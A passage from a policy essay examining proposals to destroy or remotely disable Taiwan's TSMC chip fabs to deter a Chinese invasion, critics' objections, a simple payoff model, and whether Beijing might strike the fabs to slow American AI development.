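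It is hard to make Beijing believe the threat, because a Taiwanese government whose army had lost would have good reason to spare factories that employ its people and might one day pay for rebuilding. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once an invasion was confirmed, so the government would not have to make the decision. Taiwan's leaders could also announce in peacetime that they will never let the industry fall to an adversary, which would make it embarrassing to back down. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to the engineers and plan their evacuation. In an interview about their article, McKinney explained that a conqueror can eventually replace machines, but needs skilled people to do it.

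An automatic mechanism needs a definition of invasion, which the article does not supply. Yadav and Reason wrote a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on how Taiwan might protect its chip industry. They describe one plan of attack in which China first takes Kinmen and other small islands near its coast, then the Penghu Islands, and then lands on Taiwan's west coast. A mechanism that went off at the first stage would wreck the economy over a few outlying islands. If it went off only at the last stage, Chinese commandos might reach the fabs before anyone had confirmed the invasion.

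McKinney and Harris cite Sweden as a precedent. During the Second World War, it sold iron ore to Nazi Germany, and its diplomats warned the Germans that it would disable the mines if they invaded. McKinney and Harris argue that Taiwan could make a stronger threat by also preparing missiles to hit chip plants on the mainland, including one that SMIC runs in Shanghai. The United States, South Korea and other allies would prepare a ban on chip exports to China to take effect the same day.

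Threatening to destroy the fabs is only one part of McKinney and Harris's plan, and they say that no single part would be enough to deter an invasion. Taiwan would also buy weapons suited to sinking a landing force, such as truck-mounted anti-ship missiles and sea mines, and prepare its people for a long resistance under occupation. Washington might signal that it would stop objecting to nuclear weapons in Japan, South Korea and Australia if China invaded. Harris argued in a 2022 paper for Defense Priorities, an American think tank, that Taiwan and its neighbours should do most of the work of deterring China because they have the most at stake.

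Alongside the threats, the United States would reassure Beijing that it would not lose Taiwan by waiting. Washington would repeat that it has no plans to support independence, and it could reduce some of its forces in the region once the new threats were credible. McKinney and Harris recall that in 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger he would not want Taiwan if it were handed to him, because it was "not wantable". They hope to make Taiwan unwantable again for about a decade.

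They admit their strategy accepts that China will probably conquer Taiwan if it decides to. The strategy also depends on the United States doing nothing that Beijing would take as an act of war, such as an air raid on the fabs, since China might then strike American forces first.

### Remote shutdown

McKinney returned to the proposal without Harris in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), where he traces it to the silicon shield and the *Three-Body Problem* series by the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin. In the novels, people on Earth hold off an alien invasion by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to a hostile universe. The threat works only if the aliens believe that humans would carry it out even though it would destroy them too. Taiwan could similarly threaten to destroy its EUV machines. China has none of its own but relied increasingly on chips made with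 them.

McKinney cites a May 2024 Bloomberg report that ASML can shut off its EUV machines remotely and that the Dutch government had rehearsed doing so. Taiwan's technology minister implied soon afterwards that the command could reach the machines in Taiwan over the internet. McKinney prefers a remote shutdown to demolition because it could stop every machine at nearly the same moment, with less danger of setting off charges by accident. He also thinks the involvement of ASML and the Dutch makes the threat more believable, presumably because they would not be giving the order under Chinese occupation.

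McKinney worries that the command might not arrive. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and Chinese vessels have already cut the two that serve the outlying island of Matsu, supposedly by accident. Before an invasion, China would probably cut the others and jam radio links. Taiwan has been buying satellite service from OneWeb, but McKinney considers it inadequate because OneWeb's satellites are easier to jam than those in networks such as Starlink and, unlike them, do not relay signals to each other.

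Engineers could solve this problem by making each machine stop unless it received a regular signal. But China could then halt TSMC's most advanced production by cutting cables, without invading. The existing remote shutdown carries some of the same risk, because a hacker who learned to imitate the command could stop the machines in peacetime. These risks matter much more if Beijing wants to stop the fabs than if it wants to capture them.

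A remote shutdown would also leave much of the industry intact, because packaging lines, AI server plants and TSMC's older fabs do not use EUV machines. It might not be permanent either, since ASML could presumably restart the machines. In the same article, McKinney answers the objection that demolition would lock in the worst outcome by saying that this "is exactly the point", because Beijing must expect never to have working fabs. Remote shutdown would make the threat easier to carry out, but the damage may be less permanent.

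### Would the threat change Beijing's mind?

David Sacks, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and no relation to the White House adviser of the same name, criticized the proposal in a May 2023 article for the council, *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. He argues that China wanted Taiwan before the island had a chip industry and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. A government willing to start a war for Taiwan will already have accepted the economic damage.

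Beijing gave a similar answer. On 23 December 2021 the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government body that handles relations with the island, posted an article about the American proposal on its website. International Business Times' *Taiwan Should Destroy Its Chip Industry To Deter Chinese Invasion* quotes the office's statement that China's pursuit of unification "is definitely not for TSMC".

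McKinney and Harris attribute the growing danger of war to China's military strength and Taiwan's drift away from a Chinese identity, not to chips, although Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan* credits them with the view that China would care much less about the island without its chips. McKinney answers objections like Sacks's by arguing that China has long wanted Taiwan but has not invaded because the drawbacks have always outweighed the benefits. Those benefits are greater if Beijing expects to gain an advanced chip industry than if it expects to lose its chip supply.

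Some evidence suggests that influential people in China have considered capturing the fabs. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a research group that China's main planning agency oversees, said that China "must recover Taiwan" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She also called for China to seize TSMC in that event, according to Taipei Times' *Chinese action on TSMC advocated by economist*. McKinney also cites a popular columnist who described Taiwan's chip industry as a springboard for China's economy. Neither speaks for the leadership, and McKinney concedes that their remarks do not settle the matter.

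Little historical evidence supports the proposal. The columnist Michael Turton looked up the source for the Swedish precedent, a speech by the Swedish diplomat Gunnar Hägglöf, and reported on it in the Taipei Times (2022). Hägglöf recalled telling German delegates in 1939 that Sweden could quickly blow up the power stations its mines depended on. He did not claim that the warning had any effect. He thought Sweden escaped invasion between 1940 and 1942 because Hitler's attention was elsewhere, and the mines mattered less to Germany once it held the French ones.

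Turton adds that such a threat failed in the Dutch East Indies, where Japan seized the oilfields even though it knew the Dutch would destroy them. But he also says that natural resources are "utterly unlike factories", which weakens his own example as much as the Swedish example. An army can drill new wells, but China could not have replaced an EUV machine without ASML. His criticism still holds in one respect, since neither he nor McKinney and Harris can name a threat to destroy factories that prevented an invasion.

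Another critic, Eric Chan of the US Air Force, thinks the punishment is too small to matter. In *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the dispute, Roger Cliff, a researcher at the Army War College, summarises Chan's reply in the same journal (Cliff, 2022). Cliff adds that China exports more than $600 billion worth of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone, and that this trade would almost certainly stop in a war. Both men think the extra cost of losing TSMC would be minor compared with the loss of trade and investment.

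Chan also says the reassurances are not new, since Washington already offers them. Polls in Taiwan show that a large majority wants to keep the present ambiguous status, so he thinks China loses nothing by waiting. He would deter an invasion by showing that the United States can destroy the invading force and then wear down the rest of China's military. Cliff considers that needlessly dangerous, because a Chinese government that feared for its survival might escalate. He believes a landing can still be defeated and would prepare only for that.

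Cliff's deeper objection is that no outsider can work out how much Beijing would sacrifice for Taiwan. China already enjoys nearly all the material benefits of unification through trade and investment. The remaining benefits are mostly symbolic, and a leader who thought Taiwan was slipping away for good might accept almost any loss to prevent it. Cliff still finds some merit in the proposal, because anything that makes an invasion more damaging to China helps to deter one.

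McKinney accepts that the deterrent effect is marginal and hard to measure, so the remaining disagreement with Chan and Cliff is over how large it is. Even a marginal gain would be worth having if the policy did no harm in peacetime, but Sacks and several Taiwanese officials argue that it would.

### Is destruction necessary?

Sacks's main objection is that the fabs would be useless to China anyway. They need machines, parts and technical support from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Washington could order those companies to stop supplying them. A captured TSMC could not maintain its existing equipment, let alone keep pace with competitors. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, had told legislators the same in October 2022, according to Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*. Yadav and Reason quote his remark that even if China got hold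 of the golden hen, it would not be able to lay golden eggs.

McKinney replies that statements like these are almost an invitation to take the fabs. Chinese engineers have done more than many people expected with the previous generation of lithography machines, and given enough years they might get a captured fab running well enough. Beijing can infer from a ban on parts only that it will have trouble with the machines. McKinney has the stronger argument for a war of conquest, whose planners may think in decades. In the AI race, however, the delay itself might be decisive, so a ban on parts would achieve most of what the United States needed.

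Yadav and Reason would rather see Taiwan quietly sabotage key equipment than blow up buildings. One possible target is photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, whose production depends on delicate electron beams, lasers and chemicals. They find sabotage more credible than demolition because Taiwan could do it at the last moment and without ruining the whole plant. But secret preparations cannot deter an invasion. They would keep the fabs out of Chinese hands after deterrence had failed, which is a different purpose from McKinney's.

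The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* suggests that a chip embargo would impose the loss on China more effectively than destroying the fabs. It also warns that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, so destroying TSMC might weaken its defence. A government can also lift an embargo, but an embargo would not stop China from capturing the fabs, and Chen Wenling has said that China should seize TSMC in response to sanctions.

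Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected at a conference in 2023 that destroying TSMC would do two trillion dollars of damage to the world economy within a year and bring manufacturing to a standstill. McKinney finds this objection strange, since a Chinese invasion would already have wrecked much of Taiwan and disrupted world trade. He also accuses her of assuming that Americans would keep buying advanced chips from an occupied island.

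His first answer weakens his own case. If war would stop the fabs anyway, Beijing already expects to lose them, and the threat adds little. It matters only if Beijing believes it could take the fabs in working order, for example after a quick surrender. In that case, the decision to destroy them would cause the damage Flournoy describes. McKinney can still argue that the threat is worth making because a credible one would never have to be carried out, but he cannot dismiss the damage that would follow if he is wrong.

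### Who would destroy them?

Taiwanese officials have objected most strongly to the idea that Americans might destroy the fabs. In 2023 the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that Taiwan would not tolerate an American attempt to destroy TSMC. McKinney blames Chinese disinformation for this reaction. Accounts linked to Beijing spread the claim that the United States meant to "blow up TSMC" and left out that the proposal concerned a Chinese invasion and left the decision to Taiwan's own leaders.

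Disinformation cannot be the whole explanation, because friends of Taiwan read the article in a similar way. In Turton's column, the United States would destroy the fabs, and Sacks describes a proposal for American plans. Other Americans had openly said what McKinney says he never meant. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, called for destroying the fabs and compared it to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940, after France had surrendered to Germany. Hioe (2022), writing in the magazine New Bloom, notes that O'Brien no longer held office, but also mentions a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, suggesting that the Biden administration had plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy the fabs. This is weak evidence of an official policy, but it makes the denials harder to believe.

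Elbridge Colby, whom Trump chose in December 2024 as under secretary of defence for policy, went further than McKinney and Harris. In February 2024 he wrote on X that "Disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes if China is taking over Taiwan", meaning it was the least the United States should do. Tom's Hardware reports that he did not think the job should be left to Taiwan's government or armed forces. The Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict* reports that he had taken this position repeatedly. He did so before he took office, so his statements do not establish what the Pentagon would do.

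His version addresses a weakness in the original. Beijing may doubt that a defeated Taiwanese government would destroy the country's most valuable company, but it would find an American decision to do so easier to believe, because the factories aren't American. For the same reason, the idea is repellent in Taiwan. It also breaks the condition that the United States should not become a belligerent, so it is incompatible with the 2021 article's promise to deter China without threatening a great-power war.

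Sacks says that talk of destroying the fabs helps Chinese propaganda. In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why the United States claimed to want peace while secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". When Taiwan's president gave O'Brien an award, a Chinese spokesperson accused her party of selling the island away. Beijing hopes that Taiwanese voters who distrust the United States will elect leaders more willing to accept China's terms. Yadav and Reason add that Taiwan might take American advice to destroy the fabs as a sign that the United States would not send troops. Without the fabs, the United States would also have one less reason to send them.

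The Taiwan Affairs Office has since made a similar accusation without mentioning demolition. In January 2026, responding to President Lai Ching-te's support for TSMC's investment in Arizona, it accused his government of being ready to destroy "the roots of Taiwan's industry" for the sake of independence, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*. Its spokesman Chen Binhua has also promised that unification would bring the two sides' supply chains closer together. In Taiwan News, Taipei's Mainland Affairs Council dismissed this benefit as having little appeal for the public. These statements fit poorly with the claim that Beijing has no interest in the industry, but Beijing could still be seeking unification for other reasons.

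### Capture and denial in numbers

McKinney and his critics argue mostly about Beijing's possible aim of capturing the fabs. The threat to destroy them looks different if Beijing also wants to deny them to the United States, as a small example with invented numbers can show.

Let V be the value to Beijing of capturing the fabs in working order, L its loss if they are destroyed, and D its gain from America losing their output. An invasion that captures the fabs intact yields V + D, because Beijing gets the chips and can refuse to sell them to American companies. If Taiwan destroys the fabs, the invasion yields D − L. These sums leave out the value of the island itself and the costs of war, which are the same whether or not the fabs survive. Suppose V is 3 and L is 4.

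| Beijing's action and the result | Formula | Yield when D = 2 | Yield when D = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion, fabs captured intact | V + D | 5 | 9 |
| Invasion, fabs destroyed | D − L | −2 | 2 |
| Strike on the fabs without an invasion | D − L | −2 | 2 |

In both columns, the threat lowers Beijing's payoff from an invasion by 7 points, or V + L. When D is 2, this turns a gain into a loss, as McKinney and Harris intend. When D is 6, Beijing still gains from invading, because the threat doesn't reduce D. American companies lose the same chips whether a Chinese missile or a Taiwanese charge destroys the fab. Whenever D is larger than L, Beijing would benefit on balance from the destruction that Taiwan threatens.

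The fabs would then no longer give Beijing a reason to stay away, even with the threat in place. China would not necessarily invade, because the value of the island and the losses from a war would probably matter more to its decision than anything in the table.

The table also shows that the threat could be useful even if unification is "not for TSMC". Suppose the Taiwan Affairs Office is right that captured fabs are worth nothing to Beijing, so V is 0. With D at 2, the threat still lowers the yield from 2 to −2, because China would lose its own supply.

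Like Thompson, McKinney thinks that export controls reduce L, what China would lose with the fabs. If controls brought L down from 4 to 1, an invasion that ended with destroyed fabs would yield 5 when D is 6. He adds that if China fails to find substitutes, it may see capture as the only way to catch up, which would raise V. He concludes that the controls make a credible threat more necessary. The rise in V supports that conclusion, but the fall in L weakens the punishment. A larger American lead in AI would weaken it further, because on Thompson's argument it raises D.

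The threat does not deter a strike without an invasion. No troops land to trigger the mechanism, and Taiwan cannot deter Beijing from destroying the fabs by threatening to destroy them first. The strike yields D − L with or without the threat. If anything, the threat makes a strike slightly more attractive relative to an invasion, which no longer offers the prospect of captured fabs. That would matter only to a government that cared more about American AI than about governing Taiwan, and few people think Beijing does.

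Other parts of the 2021 proposal would be more useful for deterring an attack on the fabs. McKinney and Harris want Taiwan to be able to strike chip plants on the mainland, but only in response to an invasion. Taipei could announce the same response to an attack on its fabs. If losing those plants lowered China's payoff by another 3 points, a strike would yield −1 instead of 2 when D is 6. Allied sanctions on chipmaking equipment would also lower the payoff, without a missile strike on Shanghai, to which Beijing would probably respond with much more than a strike on factories.

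### Whether American talk would weaken a later protest

If Beijing destroyed the fabs and called it sabotage of American AI, American officials would condemn the attack, and a Chinese spokesman could respond by quoting Colby and O'Brien, who both held that the fabs are too important to leave in a rival's hands. O'Brien's comparison to Britain's attack on the French fleet would be especially useful to Beijing. France had been Britain's ally weeks earlier, but Britain attacked its ships because it feared what Germany might do with them. Beijing could likewise say that it had no quarrel with the fabs' owner and acted only to keep a dangerous capability from the United States.

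The original proposal gives Beijing much less justification for striking the fabs itself. McKinney and Harris propose that Taiwan destroy its own property, by its own decision, after another country has started a war. Threatening to do so doesn't give China permission to destroy that property. Even Colby's version applies only "if China is taking over Taiwan", so Beijing could prevent the destruction by not invading, whereas Taiwan would have no similar way to prevent a Chinese strike in peacetime.

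Colby and O'Brien nevertheless give up an argument that Washington might want to use if China destroyed the fabs. Anyone who says that an outside power may destroy Taiwan's fabs without Taiwan's consent can still object to China's reasons and timing, but can hardly object that the decision belonged to Taiwan. Audiences that already distrust the United States would notice the inconsistency. Taipei would be in a stronger position to protest, because its ministers publicly rejected the idea of the United States destroying the fabs.

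If Beijing launched a missile strike on TSMC, it would have to explain why it was justified in attacking an industry it had accused others of undermining. Its foreign minister treated a supposed American plan to wreck the island as proof of bad faith, and its Taiwan office described even the building of fabs in Arizona as an attack on the roots of Taiwan's industry.

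## The case that Beijing would not hit the fabs to slow American AI

There are good reasons to think Beijing would not strike the fabs to slow American AI. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, gives some of them in the collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He discusses preventive attack, in which a state tries to weaken a rival before the rival grows more dangerous. Mueller includes chip foundries among the possible targets, along with laboratories, data centres and power plants. But he warns that Chinese leaders may have no interest in attacking American AI, because they might do better by letting the Americans go first.

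### Unification comes first

Communist Party lore holds that China's rise will be complete only when Taiwan joins the mainland, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that the party has staked its legitimacy on unification. Destroying the fabs would not bring unification any closer. It would put many Taiwanese out of work and leave Beijing with a poorer island to govern if it ever took over.

CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, an article from about 2023, argues that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic fallout. This fits Sacks's point that China wanted Taiwan before the island had a chip industry. Both points support the sceptics in part, because they make a war over chips look unlikely. But a government that would want Taiwan without a chip industry could also tolerate losing that industry.

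The sceptics have a better argument, which is that a strike without a landing would deprive Beijing of surprise in any later invasion. Taipei could call up its reserves and Washington could send more ships and aircraft to the region before Chinese troops crossed the strait.

By attacking the fabs, Beijing would also lose a stronger position it might gain by waiting. If a Taiwanese government ever accepted Chinese authority without a war, Beijing would control intact fabs and could refuse to supply American AI developers, keeping the chips for Chinese companies. Even if the machines eventually stopped for lack of foreign parts, the Americans would still lose the output.

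All of this assumes that Beijing can wait for unification. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI would soon make Taiwan impossible to take, slowing American AI would serve unification, and the political argument against a strike would be weaker.

### What China still buys from Taiwan

Export controls have cut China off from the best AI chips, but it still buys many others. According to CFR, China was importing more than $400 billion of chips a year and making only about 16% of what it needed. It had aimed to make 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Not all of the imported chips came from Taiwan, but Taiwan's customs figures for 2024 show exports of about $150 billion to mainland China and Hong Kong, nearly a third of its total exports, and chips were the largest item.

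Chinese factories put many of these chips into phones, computers and other goods for export. Without the chips, the factories would sell less and employ fewer people. Thompson's claim that China has little left to lose is therefore much more convincing for AI hardware than for the Chinese economy as a whole.

China would also lose customers. Cliff expected a war over Taiwan to end China's exports to the United States and Japan. CFR estimates that a blockade or invasion would cost the world trillions of dollars in output and cause a depression, with companies from Apple to General Motors struggling to produce anything. A strike without an invasion might bring milder sanctions. Even with no sanctions, though, a long halt at the fabs would cause much of the same chip shortage, which would hurt China's sales to the affected countries.

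Beijing might limit the harm to China by striking only the CoWoS packaging lines, which mainly handle AI chips and similar high-end processors. Phone and car chips are packaged in other ways, so wrecking the CoWoS lines would delay American AI and leave China with most of its supply of ordinary chips. But it would still be an attack on Taiwan, and foreign governments might impose the same sanctions as they would for a missile strike on the fabs.

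CFR describes the chip trade as discouraging war without weakening China's wish for the island. That seems right, but how well the trade deters an attack depends on the motive. Beijing has said for decades that it would fight to prevent Taiwan's independence. It has made no comparable commitment to stop American AI, so there is less reason to think it would accept a depression to do so.

### Retaliation against China's own AI industry

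The United States or Taiwan could answer a strike by disabling fabs and data centres in China. McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to have missiles that could reach SMIC's plant in Shanghai. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted by the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants American agencies to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres in case China is about to reach AGI first. They would have to work out which facilities to hit and with which weapons, while considering the risk of a general war. His scenario is different, but the same preparations would be useful for retaliation.

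Retaliation in kind would take away much of what Beijing hoped to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 10 units of AI computing power and adds 5 a year, while China has 3 and adds 1, and that no chips wear out. The American lead is 7 units now and would reach 19 in three years. If China stopped Taiwan's fabs and nobody replaced their output, the lead would instead shrink to 4 over those three years. If the United States then stopped China's fabs as well, the lead would stay at 7.

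In this example, retaliation ends China's chance of catching up, but Beijing is still much better off than if it had left the fabs alone. Mueller sees the same problem with tit-for-tat threats. A state that is losing the race may be willing to trade "its rook for an opponent's queen", so threatening to damage only its AI sector might not deter it. He concludes that the threat would have to include greater harm.

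Larger threats are harder to believe. Mueller thinks American conventional and nuclear forces do much to deter a large attack on American soil, where crippling the AI industry would take more than a few low-casualty strikes. A fab in Taiwan does not have the same protection, and if Washington bombed Shanghai, it would risk Chinese retaliation against American territory. Attacking the data centres would also take a large operation. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

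Beijing would at least have to take retaliation seriously, because it could not hide a missile attack. Mueller thinks it is safe to assume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and radar around Taiwan would make an anonymous attack just as unlikely there. Cyberattacks and sabotage are easier to deny, but he notes that attacks small enough to conceal may achieve less.

### What Chinese leaders think about AGI

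None of these losses would be worth accepting for a technology Beijing considered ordinary. China's public plans treat AI as very important, but they do not describe a race in which the first country to reach AGI wins for good. A 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 focus on using AI in industry, science and public services. They call for new kinds of AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

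Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see the same emphasis in what China does. Its army is building AI into autonomous systems, operational planning and battlefield simulations. Chinese researchers are also trying approaches other than large language models, including "brain-inspired" ones. Delaney observes that doubts about language models scaling up to superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Someone with those doubts has less reason to fear American data centres full of Nvidia chips, or to attack the factories that supply them.

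Mueller also suggests that Chinese leaders might stay calm even if they accept that an American company will build AGI first, because they might doubt that Washington could control the company or make good use of its system.

This is thin evidence about the beliefs of the few people who would order a strike. The State Council writes its plans to guide ministries, local governments and investors. A leadership that secretly feared an American breakthrough would not announce it there, especially if it was considering an attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that China's political system is too opaque to reveal what its top leaders think about the timing of AGI. An interest in "brain-inspired" methods might also mean that Chinese researchers expect to reach AGI by another route, not that they dismiss it.

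*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which summarises a RAND paper, says that uncertainty about what AGI will do may increase the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks. A leader in Beijing who feared the worst case might want to act early, but he would be starting a conflict over something that might never happen.

What Americans say about AI may change what Chinese leaders believe about it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Import AI 430* (2025) that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but leaders who believe it have more reason to attack. Mueller advises the country in the lead to avoid overselling AGI's military potential when its rival is nervous. He admits that Washington has little influence over this, because AI companies have strong incentives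 to make large claims that attract investment.

### Would losing the race be fatal?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not end nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other. The United States would need to find and disable almost all of China's nuclear weapons before any were launched. China could make this extremely difficult by moving its missiles around, using decoys and keeping launch systems off computer networks. American leaders could not test the attack in advance, so even with a very capable AI they could not be sure the attack would work.

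Fearon also argues that even if the United States had a perfect missile defence, a rival could smuggle nuclear devices into the country or release underwater drones near American ports. He concludes that AGI would give its owner limited power to coerce a state such as China, which could answer threats over vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, Beijing could lose the AGI race and remain secure, so it would lack the best reason for a desperate attack on the fabs.

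Fearon's argument is less reassuring about Taiwan. He accepts that AGI could help an army take or defend territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent. He guesses that it would favour defenders, because attackers crossing open ground would be exposed to better sensors and weapons. A fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would face a similar problem. American AI might therefore end China's hope of taking the island by force without threatening China's survival. A Chinese leader who cared most about unification could find that a strong reason to act.

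Mueller would add that leaders act on what they expect, even if Fearon's analysis is correct. In earlier work, he listed four kinds of power that enthusiasts attribute to AGI: military and cyber weapons that nobody can resist, defences that stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools that manipulate a rival's politics. Fearon's case mainly concerns the first two. Growth could still change the balance of power over time. The Communist Party might also fear political manipulation more than most governments do, although Fearon thinks control over public opinion on that scale is fanciful.

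### Cheaper ways to compete

Mueller's main alternative to an attack is a "fast follower" strategy. China would let American companies pay for the research and make the mistakes, then copy what worked and use it more effectively. Spying would be a priority, but sabotage would be counterproductive because it would slow the work China wanted to copy. China has the people to attempt this strategy. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it has nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, along with ample data from more than 1.1 billion internet users.

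Copying can't fully replace chips. A Chinese company that stole a finished model would avoid much of the cost of developing it, but would still need computing power to improve it or run it for millions of users. China would also have to catch up before the lead became too large to close. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that using AI to do AI research could turn a lead of months into a permanent one, following closely behind would fail when it mattered most.

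Beijing could bring back its rare-earth controls and then lift them in return for concessions, but it could not offer to restore a ruined fab. Trade restrictions are therefore far more useful for bargaining over chip exports or AI rules, and they don't require China to start a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think this economic leverage may diminish over time, presumably as other countries find new suppliers. A leader who expected it to run out might use it more aggressively while it lasted.

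Beijing could also wait and let its military position improve, as Thompson thinks it has been doing. Waiting requires no decision about AGI and keeps every other option open. It becomes dangerous for Beijing only if AI reverses the trend, and even then Beijing would need to recognise the change in time. Mazarr, like other critics of MAIM, sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Without a clear warning, Beijing would usually have a reason to wait another few months.

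### Burdette and Demelash on preventive attack

In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to three scenarios. They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but higher when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one.

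A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, words the comparison more broadly, with "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war. The difference matters for Taiwan because Beijing might hope a strike on the fabs would not lead to war. A low probability of war does not rule out a smaller attack, although an attack on TSMC would be so large that the two risks are hard to separate.

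The finding about monopolies counts against Thompson's scenario, in which the trailing country attacks the leading country's supplier. One likely explanation is that a government with AGI would already know what the technology could do and might use it to make an attack less risky, while a government without AGI would have to act on a forecast and face the stronger side's response. On this reasoning, an American attack on Chinese AI is the greater danger while the United States leads.

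The fabs could still become a target if China took the lead in AI. It would then know how much AGI was worth, and stopping TSMC would make it harder for American companies to catch up. Beijing would be attacking to keep its advantage, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely kind of preventive attack. A Chinese breakthrough might be at least as dangerous for the fabs as the American one that most warnings assume.

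Clark quotes four variables from the RAND study: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The odds of an attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and that whoever builds AGI first will stay ahead.

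Experts disagree about how fast the change will be. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks it would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. China would have years to adapt on Mueller's timetable, but a leader who accepted Brundage's might feel pressure to act, especially if armies could adopt the technology as quickly.

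Taiwan's fabs are unusually exposed on the second variable. The RAND study recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that no single site is essential. Mueller adds that protecting most of an AI industry may achieve little if an enemy can choose to attack the part left unprotected. TSMC's plants are far fewer than the hundreds of American targets that Mazarr has in mind, which makes them a weak point in an industry that is otherwise hard to cripple.

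The sceptics' strongest argument is that an attack would harm China itself, for the economic and military reasons above. The fourth variable is harder to judge. Beijing may expect the United States to make unacceptable demands once it has AGI, and public discussion of strikes on Chinese data centres could strengthen that belief. But the two countries still trade and negotiate. If Chinese leaders think they can tolerate a stronger United States, they have much less reason to risk an attack now.

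### When the costs may not deter

One can accept nearly all of these arguments and still worry about an attack, because losses deter a leader only if he expects to be better off by holding back. A leader who expected permanent defeat might not expect that. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race could feel similarly desperate.

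After the United States cut off Japan's oil, Japanese officials could calculate how long their stocks would last, whereas Chinese leaders would have no similar way to calculate the time left before an American breakthrough. Still, Japan's example shows that a government may go to war with poor prospects if it thinks peace will ruin it, so evidence that a strike would hurt China more than it helped does not rule one out.

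Game theory does not firmly support the sceptics either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when the game is played only once. A single round leaves out much of what would restrain Beijing, including later sanctions and its hopes for Taiwan. When Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, the model can also produce conditions for cooperation.

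In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash write that leaders would have to believe two things before they might "roll the iron dice". The first is that AGI is about to leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. The second is that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

A desperate leader in Beijing might find the fabs tempting because he might persuade himself that Washington would show more restraint over a factory in Taiwan than over data centres in Virginia or Texas. A missile attack on those data centres would kill people on American soil and would very probably start the general war he wanted to avoid.

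## How much American AI would lose, and how soon

Even if Washington held back, a strike on Taiwan would help Beijing only if it slowed American AI enough to matter. That depends on how much of the American supply of AI hardware still passes through Taiwan and how far American developers could get with the chips they already have.

### Wafers in Taiwan and Arizona

The leading AI chips start as wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes, according to *AI Chip Components* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The lengths are names for generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer generation. TSMC makes most of these wafers in Taiwan but now makes some in Arizona. In July 2026, its first Arizona fab was increasing production on a 4-nanometre process and contributing to profits (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial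 hurdles*). That month, the fab also produced some of the first American-made GB300 processors, the Nvidia product that then dominated new AI servers.

The second Arizona fab should start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than TSMC had planned. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October results call, reports that builders have finished the fab and engineers are installing the machines. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that a third fab may contribute as early as 2028. TSMC has begun preparing the ground for a fourth, and Donald Trump is due to break ground on a further phase in Phoenix on 4 December. Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC's Arizona Expansion* puts the company's planned American investment at $265 billion and the number of fabs and packaging plants at 12.

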